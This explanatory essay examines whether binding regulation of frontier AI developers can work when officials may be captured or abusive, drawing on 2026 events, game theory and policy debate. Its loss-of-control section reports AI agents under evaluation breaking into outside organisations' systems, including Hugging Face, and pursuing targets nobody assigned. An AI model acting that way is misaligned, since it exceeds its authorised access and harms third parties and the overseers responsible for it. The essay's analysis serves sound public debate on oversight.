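# Government regulation of frontier AI when the regulator is not trusted

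## The risks, the companies and the powers a government has

Frontier AI regulation means the rules, proposed or in force, that governments apply to frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Some rules only require a developer to publish how it tests its models. Others would let an official forbid a release or bar the company from developing such models altogether. The debate over these rules is partly about how dangerous the systems are and whether the companies will address the danger voluntarily. It is just as much about whether officials would use these powers for public safety or for something else.

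### A small group of companies

American frontier developers include OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude), Google, Meta and xAI. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, counted five to ten such firms in the United States and wrote that a frontier system costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to produce.

Much of that money goes on computing power. A model starts out as a structure of random numbers, and training adjusts them over a huge body of data until the model can write software or pass an exam. Smith (2024) explains in *Licensing Frontier AI Development* that this takes thousands of specialised chips working together. Some developers do not own enough chips, so they rent them from Microsoft, Google or Amazon. Skilled staff are also scarce, which limits the number of rivals. Smith found that expertise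 in machine learning was concentrated in industry and universities and lacking in the federal government, which leaves a would-be regulator short of people able to check what a company tells it.

High costs limit how many companies can build the most advanced models, but they do less to limit how many can later match a particular capability. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to o3-mini, a small OpenAI model that matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding only a few months after o1 came out. A dangerous capability that only a handful of companies can produce this year may soon be within reach of many more, including some outside the United States, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek.

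### Lab-driven risk

Lab-driven risk is danger to the public from how frontier developers build, test, secure and release their models. The term excludes much of what people dislike about AI, such as biased loan decisions and fraud using cloned voices, because those harms depend mostly on what a user does with an ordinary product.

One kind of risk is that AI models could help attackers. A model that can find weaknesses in software can help defenders repair them, but it can also help criminals or hostile states exploit them. A model that knows enough biology might help someone make a weapon. The evidence for these two risks is uneven. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, treats the danger to cybersecurity as already present and says only that biological risks "may soon follow".

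Theft is a separate worry because someone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run the model elsewhere without the developer's permission and remove its safeguards. Smith lists foreign states, independent hackers and the developer's own insiders among the possible culprits.

Another risk is AI that speeds up AI research. According to *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), engineers at some frontier developers report that current models write most of the code for the next ones. Each model could then help build a better one, at a pace that leaves everyone outside the company little time to react. Amodei lists this among the things to test for because it could accelerate the other dangers. It is difficult for a regulator to oversee because the work happens inside the company and there may be no product on sale to inspect.

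The last kind of risk is loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside what its developer has authorised and the developer fails to prevent it. Until 2026, discussion of this risk relied heavily on laboratory experiments. Between July and September of that year, several developers disclosed incidents of this kind that affected computers belonging to outsiders.

The systems involved were agents, which carry out a task over many steps by themselves. On 16 July Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets, disclosed an intrusion. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that it was handling the incident with Hugging Face. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the intrusion had occurred during an evaluation of OpenAI's models (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). Hugging Face found that the only customer content the intruder had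 reached was five datasets, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own tests. On 30 July the company reported that in three of more than 141,000 test runs, its models had broken into the systems of real organisations, the earliest in April (Chan, 2026, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*). Two of the three organisations had not noticed. A week later, *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident* (Maundrill, 2026) reported a similar incident involving a Meta model. By 26 September, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents (Mills, 2026, *Scoop*), though that figure gives little indication of how many did any harm.

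These incidents fall far short of the catastrophes that advocates of regulation have in mind, and nobody has reported an injury. They do establish that containment failed at three of the leading developers during testing. A rule that applied only when a model went on sale would have missed them all. The incidents also show how much the public depends on the companies for information. Anthropic looked for such incidents without any reported legal order to do so, and urged its competitors to do the same. California alleges in a lawsuit that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 losses of control but had made 27 public. No court has yet tested the claim.

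### Why a company may spend too little on safety

In economics, an externality is a cost that falls on people outside a transaction. The textbook case is a factory that pours waste into a river. The factory saves the price of a filter, its customers get cheaper goods, and the fishermen downstream bear the damage. This can happen without malice, because the damage never appears in the factory's accounts.

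For example, suppose an AI developer can spend $10 million on a safeguard that lowers by one percentage point the chance of an accident that would do $5 billion of damage. The safeguard prevents $50 million of damage on average, so the public as a whole should want it. But if the company expects to bear only a tenth of the damage, through lawsuits, lost customers and higher insurance, the safeguard saves it only $5 million on average. A company that considers only its own finances won't spend $10 million to save $5 million.

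In general, suppose a safeguard costs *c* and lowers the probability of an accident by *d*, and that the accident would cause total harm *H*, of which the company would bear a share *s*. The safeguard is worth buying for society when *d* × *H* is greater than *c*, but for the company only when *s* × *d* × *H* is greater than *c*. The company will therefore not buy a safeguard whose cost lies between those two amounts.

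Much therefore depends on *s*. Liability law raises it, as does a reputation worth keeping. Bankruptcy caps it, because a company cannot pay out more than it owns, however large the disaster. Undetected harm also lowers it, because victims who do not know of a break-in, like the two organisations that had not noticed Anthropic's models in their systems, cannot seek compensation. Competition can raise the cost of a safeguard above its price, because a month of extra testing may let a rival release first.

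The same reasoning can also count against strict rules, because benefits spill over too. A company that releases a useful model captures only part of its value, so a rule that delays the release also harms people who had no say in it. Winter and Bullock cite nuclear power, where they think regulatory barriers have probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths from air pollution that cleaner plants would have prevented. The externality is a reason for someone outside the company to intervene, but it doesn't determine how forcefully they should do so.

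### The tools, from weak to strong

Governments can leave frontier AI to existing law and voluntary commitments, which are public promises about safety that no law enforces. Their other tools differ mainly in what they allow an official to stop.

| Tool | What the developer must do | What officials can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure duty | Publish its safety procedures and test results, and report serious incidents | Nothing directly; they can punish silence or false statements |
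| Audit | Let an outside body test its models or inspect its safety practice | Nothing, unless the law attaches a consequence to a bad finding |
| Approval before release | Wait until a designated body has agreed to a particular model | That model |
| Licence | Hold a government permission in order to operate, and keep to its terms | All of the company's frontier work |
| Public ownership | Give up the work, or do it under the state | Everything, since the government is now the developer |

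California and New York already have disclosure laws for frontier developers. An audit goes further than disclosure because someone other than the company looks at the evidence. This third-party assessor may be a government agency or a private firm.

Amodei wants to go as far as government approval. He compares frontier models to aircraft, which the Federal Aviation Administration must certify, and he would let the government block or reverse a release that outside tests had shown to be too dangerous. He would limit this power to the risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and he asks for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". His own company would have to obey such a rule, but it might do so more easily than a smaller competitor could. That is a reason to judge the proposal on its content and not on the sacrifice he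 appears to be making.

Approval applies to a model and a licence to a company, much as a regulator certifies an aircraft and separately allows an airline to fly. Writers do not always distinguish the two. Smith uses "licence" for permission to assemble the chips, train the model or release it. In his example, Microsoft would need a licence for its data centres, and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to offer it to customers. The last of these amounts to approval before release. The earlier ones would apply during the period when the agents of summer 2026 got loose, and when, as Smith warned, a rival state might steal a half-finished model from an insecure site.

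The most extensive form of government intervention is for the state to build frontier AI itself. Winter and Bullock describe the forecast of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, who expects the US government to bar private companies from building the most powerful systems and to spend trillions of dollars on a state project, perhaps from 2027 or 2028. State ownership would remove the company's motive to skimp on safety, but it would also remove the separation between the developer and the body that checks it.

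### Who would use them in the United States

Only Congress can create a national approval regime or licence with a firm basis in statute. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November 2026 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), so from January 2027 any federal bill has to pass a Democratic Congress and a Republican White House. In the meantime, the president can direct agencies by executive order. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 invites developers to give the government early access to their models but expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing or clearance, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. If companies still wait for government consent that no statute requires, the result is de facto licensing.

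The Commerce Department is the most likely home for federal rules because it contains the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* describes CAISI as the unit that evaluates advanced models for safety and capabilities. By October 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, puts the office's funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, and adds that it has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its findings. The office also lacks a secure legal basis. A House committee advanced a bill to write it into law only in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

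States can pass their own laws, and their attorneys general can investigate and sue. Fifteen states joined in demanding answers from OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California filed its lawsuit on 16 November. Courts decide such cases and also hear companies that accuse an agency of exceeding its powers, so they are a check on both the regulator and the developer.

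### Two ways a regulator can go wrong

Regulatory capture occurs when companies come to steer their regulator for their own benefit. For example, a town's taxi commission might consist of people from the established taxi firms and turn down applications for new permits every year, always on grounds of safety, while fares stay high.

Political abuse occurs when officials use a regulatory power for ends outside its purpose. For example, a mayor might send health inspectors to the restaurant of a man who campaigned against him, while dirtier kitchens stay open. The mayor is serving himself at a business's expense, whereas the taxi commission serves the businesses it oversees, so a remedy for one problem may do nothing for the other. Barring taxi owners from the commission would not restrain the mayor, and putting the commission under the mayor's direct orders could stop it from favoring taxi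 businesses but let him abuse its powers instead.

People can fear both political interference and industry influence at the same office. When CAISI officials were asked to report informally to the White House, critics told the Associated Press that the office's decisions might become political and that it might soften its findings to please the industry. Others thought closeness to the president could bring the office prominence and money. The small number of developers strengthens both fears, because five to ten companies can easily organise to influence an agency, and an official with a grudge can easily single one out.

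The distrust objection builds on these two faults. It holds that binding AI regulation is unworkable, or worse than none, when the public cannot trust the officials who would enforce it, because officials with enough power to stop a dangerous model can also use that power to protect a favoured company or ruin a critic. People who trust the present government may also have reason to share the objection, since a law usually outlasts the officials who first apply it.

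## Deciding whether the rules should be binding

If frontier developers voluntarily kept adequate safety promises, no official would need the power to stop them, and distrust of the regulator would matter far less. The case for binding rules therefore depends first on how well voluntary commitments work.

Supporters of voluntary commitments point to how little anyone knows about the risks. A legislature that wrote detailed safety tests into law today might choose the wrong ones and be slow to correct them. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, suggested that companies publish rough safety policies early and revise them often, as they do with their products. He had in mind "if-then" commitments, in which a company promises certain safeguards if its models reach a certain capability. Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, accepted that early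 versions would be vague and thinly justified, but he thought waiting for mature research could take decades.

Supporters of binding rules first point to competition, because a company that wants to be careful may still fear what a less careful rival would do while it slowed down.

### A race between two companies

Suppose two developers must each decide whether to slow down for safety work or race ahead. The numbers below stand for everything a developer cares about, including profits and avoiding a disaster. If both slow down, each gets 3. If both race, neither gains on the other and both run a greater risk, so each gets 2. If only one races, it takes most of the market and gets 4, while the other gets 1.

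| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing if B slows, and 2 by racing and 1 by slowing if B races. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both slowed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, a term that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied to the frontier developers.

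Now suppose a law takes 2 from any company that races. If its rival slows, a company now gets 2 from racing and 3 from slowing. If its rival races, it gets 0 from racing and 1 from slowing. Slowing is therefore best for both companies, so each gets 3 and neither pays the penalty.

Any penalty above 1 would have the same effect if the regulator always catches offenders. If it catches fewer, the penalty must be larger. For example, if it catches only half of them, a penalty of 2 averages out to 1 for a racing company, which only cancels the gain from racing, so the penalty must exceed 2.

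The example shows why a company might sincerely ask for a law that restricts it. The company gives up the chance to race and gets an assurance that its rival has given it up too. A company might also ask for such a law to burden smaller competitors, and we can't tell from the example which motive a company has.

### When a promise can hold without law

Real companies face the same rivals year after year, so they can punish a broken promise themselves. Suppose A and B promise to slow down, and each intends to race permanently if the other breaks its promise. A company that cheats gains 1 in the current round (4 instead of 3) but loses 1 in every later round (2 instead of 3).

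Let *v* be the value a company puts on the next round as a fraction of the present one. The later losses are then worth *v* + *v*² + *v*³ + … = *v* / (1 − *v*). Keeping the promise is worthwhile when that sum is at least 1, so when *v* is at least one half. A company that values next year's results at 80% of this year's will keep its promise, but one that expects to run out of money by the spring may not.

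The threat also depends on each company seeing what the other does. If cheating goes unnoticed for one extra round, the cheating company gains twice before the punishment starts, and *v* must be at least about 0.71. Outside inspection can therefore help companies keep their promises even when the inspector cannot punish anyone.

A third company can break the arrangement. Suppose C never promised anything and races regardless of what A and B do. If C can take the market from anyone who slows, A and B each again get 1 for slowing and 2 for racing. They can't deter C by threatening to race, because C is already racing.

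The arrangement would also break down if AI that builds better AI gave one company an advantage that nobody could overcome, because retaliation would come too late. Even the possibility could be enough to break it. A company that values the next round at 80% of this one, but sees a 40% chance that this round will settle the race, in effect values the next round at only 48%, just below the 50% it needs. A legal penalty doesn't depend on a next round, though officials would still have to impose it before the lead became decisive.

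This all assumes a high payoff for racing while the other company slows down. If that payoff were 2.5 instead of 4, because reckless companies lost customers and lawsuits, each company would willingly slow down if it trusted the other to do the same. A credible promise would then be enough. Much of the argument over binding rules is about how large that payoff is.

### How companies kept the promises of 2023

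In July 2023 the Biden White House announced eight voluntary commitments from seven companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple joined the following year. The signatories promised, among other things, to have employees and outsiders try to make their models misbehave, to protect model weights from theft, and to report what their models could and could not do. The commitments were to last until regulations on the same issues took effect.

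In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked all 16 companies. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text, and looked for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company on every indicator. They agreed at first in about three out of four cases and settled the rest with their colleagues. They blamed many of the disagreements on the vague wording of the commitments.

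The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 76.7%, while Apple came last with 13.3%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74.4%, while the other ten companies averaged 40.7%.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, and the individual scores fit 17%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public safety information with the government.

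A zero in this study means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that the company broke a promise. The companies had not promised to publish most of this information, and a firm might have good reasons to keep its defences against theft secret. Other scores are too generous. The commitment to label AI-made sound and images scored 92.2%, partly because several signatories made no such models and passed automatically. Every company reported its models' capabilities, but probably would have done so anyway to sell them.

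The study also has no comparison group of companies that promised nothing, so it can't show how much the commitments changed behaviour. It does show that, on average, the public was unable to confirm nearly half of the companies' promises. Rivals and voters can hardly punish a broken promise when they can't tell that it has been broken.

### A dropped pledge and several real pauses

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a set of if-then commitments. A new version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the company's pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In the race example, Anthropic was declining a payoff of 1.

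Karnofsky expects companies to revise their policies under his approach, so a revision is not in itself a breach of faith. But Anthropic's pledge mattered most when keeping it would be expensive, and the company could remove it on its own authority. A company can't weaken a law by itself, although legislators can.

Five months later, developers did stop some of their work, though no law required it. Axios reported that Altman said the Hugging Face break-in had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, adds that OpenAI slowed its wider development and paused work on its next model, Astra. Anthropic wrote on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

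In the autumn Anthropic went further and delayed pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, by at least six weeks to improve the next model's security and behaviour. Amodei announced this in a post that Common Dreams reproduces in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). No safety incident prompted this delay, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the announcement. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

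These pauses show that a company can stop despite competition. They are weaker evidence that companies will stop for long enough. OpenAI paused after a public embarrassment, when continuing might have led to another, and each company decided for itself what to halt and when to resume. Meanwhile, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

Anthropic's own rules give an idea of how much difference a law might make. When the company trains a model that advances the frontier, it now waits 14 days before using it in research on future models, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require everyone to wait 60 to 90 days. That is at least four times as long as the delay his company has adopted alone, as one would expect from a developer that values caution but worries about being overtaken.

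### The call to pace the frontier

Many of the people who build these systems want a way to slow down together. By the end of July 2026, employees of frontier developers were signing an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", and Zvi Mowshowitz counted 1,224 signatures in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" its work. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and legal means of pacing automated AI research, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

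The signatories disagreed about how much compulsion this would take. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear reaction and said survival required a coordinated slowdown. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, preferred that the developers design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government steps in, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

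In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues were cautious about the letter from outside the industry. They favoured preparing for a slowdown but were unsure that its benefits would outweigh the harm from badly designed regulation.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei argued that companies should slow the improvement of their models now, because AI had begun to speed up AI development and because the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had pursued targets that nobody had given them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is his own forecast, and the July attack did little economic harm.

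Amodei also said he had not supported a slowdown in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to reveal much about how a dangerous AI system might behave, so researchers could have done little with the extra time. He now thinks another year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports a plan that starts with outside evaluators inside each company. Companies in democratic countries would then adopt common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and the last step would be an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. The co-founder prefers regulation because it would also cover developers that refuse to cooperate, but since laws take time, he wants companies to set standards together in the meantime.

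Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier and promised to admit evaluators on similar terms. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right", but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips most developers depend on, likewise said that companies should not release products they lack confidence in, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership*. Holding back a release would not have prevented the summer's break-ins, which happened during testing.

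### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside a developer with roughly an employee's access, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside a bank. They can watch a model during training and check whether the company follows its own safety rules. In the race example, evaluators shorten the time a company can cheat unnoticed.

Anthropic announced its first partner, the consulting firm Accenture, on 18 September. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years and that Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly, though Anthropic says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. The same day, more than 100 researchers published a letter asking that evaluators be "meaningfully independent". They wanted to exclude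 firms that a frontier developer owns or governs, or that do other significant business with one, and to rule out any payment that depends on the findings.

A closer test came in October, when Anthropic brought in six people from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do and investigates how they behave. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms. The METR staff have company computers, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors, but they can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks and incidents, but it can black out narrowly defined passages. METR can publicly dispute those redactions without revealing the hidden text.

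These are real concessions, since Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit reviewing part of the company's August risk report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Mowshowitz praises the commitment in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* but thinks neither company has delivered the full access it promised, because both have trade secrets to protect.

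METR takes no money from AI companies, though critics point to its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Developers also still choose their evaluators and write the terms, which is a more basic limit. An evaluator can tell the public that a company has broken a promise, but can't make the company stop.

### Sacks's reply and how far the answer goes

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, replied to Amodei and Altman in a 13 September post quoted in Townhall (2026). He told them to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models frightened them. He argued that they needed nobody's permission because OpenAI and Anthropic were a duopoly and, by their own account, their lead was widening. He added that they had selfish reasons to be careful, since a damaging cyberattack would expose them to huge lawsuits and customers dislike models that behave unpredictably. Making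 restraint conditional on new regulation looked to him like a bid for regulatory capture.

Sacks is right that a single company can act. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, so a developer needs no exemption to slow down by itself, as Anthropic did two months later.

His claim about a duopoly is weaker. Freedom Bunker reports that Google says its Gemini 4 Neon, released in November, ranks first on an independent index of coding agents. One company's claim about one index doesn't establish who leads the field. But if Google is close behind, a pause by the two leaders gives it a chance to gain on them, as the pause by A and B did for C.

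The leading companies could not safely solve the problem by private agreement either. According to Lawfare, if a court treated a joint pause as a restriction of output, the agreement would be illegal per se, so the companies could not defend it by pointing to its benefits. The risk depends on how firmly they commit. *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) describes four versions, in which developers each pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree among themselves to pause, hire a common auditor whose findings would trigger a pause, or obey a law that requires one. Holland & Knight says existing exemptions for joint research give only partial protection. Sacks dismisses the request for an exemption as a plan for a cartel, as do other critics.

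The remaining disagreement is about the payoffs. Sacks in effect argues that lawsuits and lost customers already impose the penalty that a law would add. They impose some of it, and OpenAI's pause after the break-in fits his account. But a company doesn't bear all the losses from a disaster, and customers can't react to dangers they never see, such as poorly guarded model weights. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei's answer that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

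That answer explains why voluntary restraint by the leaders would probably be too short and would leave out their rivals. But it doesn't justify waiting for Congress before they use whatever lead they have, and it doesn't show that any particular law would be well designed. Amodei himself wrote in an August exchange with Sacks and others that the effect of regulation "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of", according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026).

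A national law would also leave out some competitors, because American penalties don't bind Chinese developers. In June, Sacks put the American lead at six to nine months in Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*, and concluded that every month counts. Amodei estimates that the lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. By either estimate, the United States could use its own rules to slow its developers by some months and still keep the lead. A delay of the year or two that Amodei hopes for would require China to slow down as well, either by agreement or because of export controls on advanced chips.

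### The White House accord

A binding federal law also faces a political obstacle. Wiblin reports in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development, but Trump opposes binding regulation and can veto a bill. Overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 250 representatives, so they would need many Republicans to join them.

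Trump has chosen a voluntary approach. On 29 September he signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. The accord created no legal duty, but according to Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks*, he called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing".

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the accord. Each company agrees to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities during training and use, and to ensure that they don't break into other systems. It also agrees to have an internal team check those controls, to have an independent outside auditor assess them, and to appoint an independent board committee to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems. The signatories accept that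 it may later make sense to turn these steps into law.

The accord makes an important improvement on the 2023 commitments, because every signatory has now promised to let an outsider check its controls. It also covers models in training, so a company's controls should be working before it has a product to sell. But it names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so two companies could pass very different tests. Wang and colleagues had recommended that future commitments specify what evidence would show they were being kept and let the public verify it, but the accord sends the auditors' findings to the company's own board.

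The signatories met administration officials on 3 December and agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of the month, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also promised to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, and said they would "aim" to have the board committees review compliance by the same day. The accord sets no legal penalty for missing these dates.

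## Stating and testing the objection from distrust

A law could add the penalty that the White House accord lacks, but officials would then decide whom to punish. The distrust objection is that this makes binding rules either unworkable or worse than no rules, which are two separate claims.

A rule is unworkable if it fails to make AI safer, for example because the officials who enforce it can't tell a dangerous model from a safe one. The public then pays for paperwork and may gain a false sense of security. A rule is worse than nothing if it leaves people worse off overall than they would be without it, which can happen even when it makes AI safer. Suppose a licensing office stops every dangerous model but also refuses a licence to any company whose chatbot criticises the president. The loss of free speech might outweigh the gain in safety.

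The difference matters because more money and better staff would help an office that can't do its job but would make an abusive office more effective.

### Officials with the wrong incentives

Maxwell Tabarrok (2024), in *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, accepted that AI companies put the world at risk but denied that this was enough to justify government control. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Officials respond mainly to what affects their own country before the next election.
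2. Most of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall on other countries and later generations, so officials will do little to prevent it.
3. Officials do gain from military strength and from favours to small, well-organised groups, so they will use their power over AI for those ends.
4. Therefore, government control will probably make the most dangerous uses of AI worse and limit its benefits.

Tabarrok's main historical example is nuclear technology. Governments restricted civilian nuclear power while racing each other to build the most dangerous weapons ever made. He also cites the National Environmental Policy Act, which American environmentalists won around 1970. The act has exemptions for oil, gas and highways but not for solar farms, wind farms or high-speed rail, so it now slows the move to clean energy. Tabarrok thinks AI safety campaigners should not expect to do much better.

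He found early signs of the same thing in a Senate hearing in May 2023. Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Sam Altman's warning that superhuman AI might threaten humanity's existence, then suggested that Altman had been thinking of AI's effect on jobs.

These examples show that a safety law can end up serving other purposes, but not that this usually happens. The same environmental movement also won limits on air pollution, and Tabarrok does not weigh their benefits against the damage he describes.

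Another problem with the nuclear example is that a government can build AI weapons whether or not it regulates private developers, so leaving them unregulated would not prevent an arms race. A commenter replying to Tabarrok on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI risk, asked how not regulating AI was supposed to keep governments from working on it.

Events have also weakened his claim that officials will ignore the danger because it lies beyond the next election. When he wrote, he thought no government would consider regulating AI that acts against human interests. By September 2026 the White House was asking companies to promise that their models would not break into other systems. If Amodei's forecast of a hugely costly attack by AI agents within a year is right, much of the damage would fall on voters who can still punish the officials in charge. Officials still have little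 incentive to address slower or more distant dangers.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, replied that supporters of regulation already knew how often it misfires, but supported it because they expected a world without it to be even more dangerous. Richard Ngo distrusted this kind of reasoning. He argued that if people who think disaster is likely are mistaken, their drastic remedies could themselves cause a disaster. He thought the strictest proposals had a significant chance of producing totalitarian government, or of giving control of AI to officials who were worse than the companies at making it safe.

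Kokotajlo compared regulation to surgery, which often goes badly but makes sense for a patient who would otherwise die. The comparison works only if catastrophe is likely without regulation. Someone who puts that risk at 80% can reasonably accept a dangerous remedy that someone who puts it at 10% should refuse, even if the two agree about how governments behave.

### Vague terms in the hands of a despot

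In March 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, made a different argument. He was writing after the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for refusing to lift two restrictions on military use of its models. Patel was less concerned that officials would neglect AI safety than that they would use it as a pretext:

1. A law against AI disasters will rely on broad terms such as "catastrophic risk", "threats to national security" and "autonomy risk".
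2. The officials who enforce the law will decide what these terms cover.
3. Some future officials will want to control what AI tells people and whose orders it obeys.
4. AI will eventually do most of the work in companies, armies and government offices, so control over it will amount to control over society.
5. Therefore, the law would give a would-be despot an extremely powerful tool.

In Patel's examples, officials could call a model manipulative because it tells users that the administration's tariffs are misguided, or a threat to national security because it refuses to help with mass surveillance. They could even forbid companies from giving a model its own sense of right and wrong, on the grounds that a model able to refuse an order poses an autonomy risk.

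These cases are hypothetical, but he also offers a real one. The Patriot Act of 2001 let the government collect records "relevant" to an investigation. The National Security Agency used that word to justify collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, arguing that some might prove useful later. A secret court approved the programme, and the public learned of it only when Edward Snowden leaked documents in 2013.

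The phone records are good evidence that officials will stretch a vague word when nobody outside can object, but weaker evidence that every AI law must contain one. A legislature could define fairly precisely what it means for a model to help someone break into a power grid or make a known pathogen. Loss of control, which is close to the "autonomy risk" that worries Patel, is much harder to define. But the incidents of summer 2026 drew more public attention to it than to any other risk, so a law that left it out to avoid vague terms would miss much of what people now want regulated.

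Patel grants that there is "no world where the government doesn't regulate AI in some way" and that rules could help companies that fear being undercut by less careful rivals. But he doesn't know how to design a regulator that officials would not be tempted to abuse. He would rather ban particular destructive uses, such as cyberattacks, and pass laws against the government's own misuse of AI.

Bans on particular uses would give officials less discretion, but they would do little about lab-driven risk. Hacking was already illegal when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and nobody at the company had told them to do it. Such a ban mostly determines whom courts can punish afterwards, and doesn't require a developer to secure its tests beforehand.

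Some people who want much stricter rules share part of Patel's fear. David Krueger, a former Cambridge professor who helped set up Britain's AI Safety Institute, thinks AI will more likely than not end humanity unless governments change course. Yet in an interview with Henri Mattila, in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, he said it would be "pretty dangerous from the concentration-of-power point of view" for the government to let advanced AI exist and monitor what everyone does with it on every computer. Krueger would rather remove the specialised chips and data centres, which are few enough for officials to find without spying on the whole population. His proposal needs less surveillance but would cause far more economic disruption.

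### Regulators who serve the companies

Another version of the objection concerns regulatory capture. Tabarrok touches on it when he writes about favours to organised groups, and people who replied to him developed it further:

1. A few frontier developers have an enormous stake in how officials write and enforce the rules, while each member of the public has a small one.
2. The developers also have most of the expertise, so officials depend on them for information and staff.
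3. The developers will therefore have more influence over the regulator than the public has.
4. Therefore, the rules will restrain the leading developers very little and may burden their smaller rivals.

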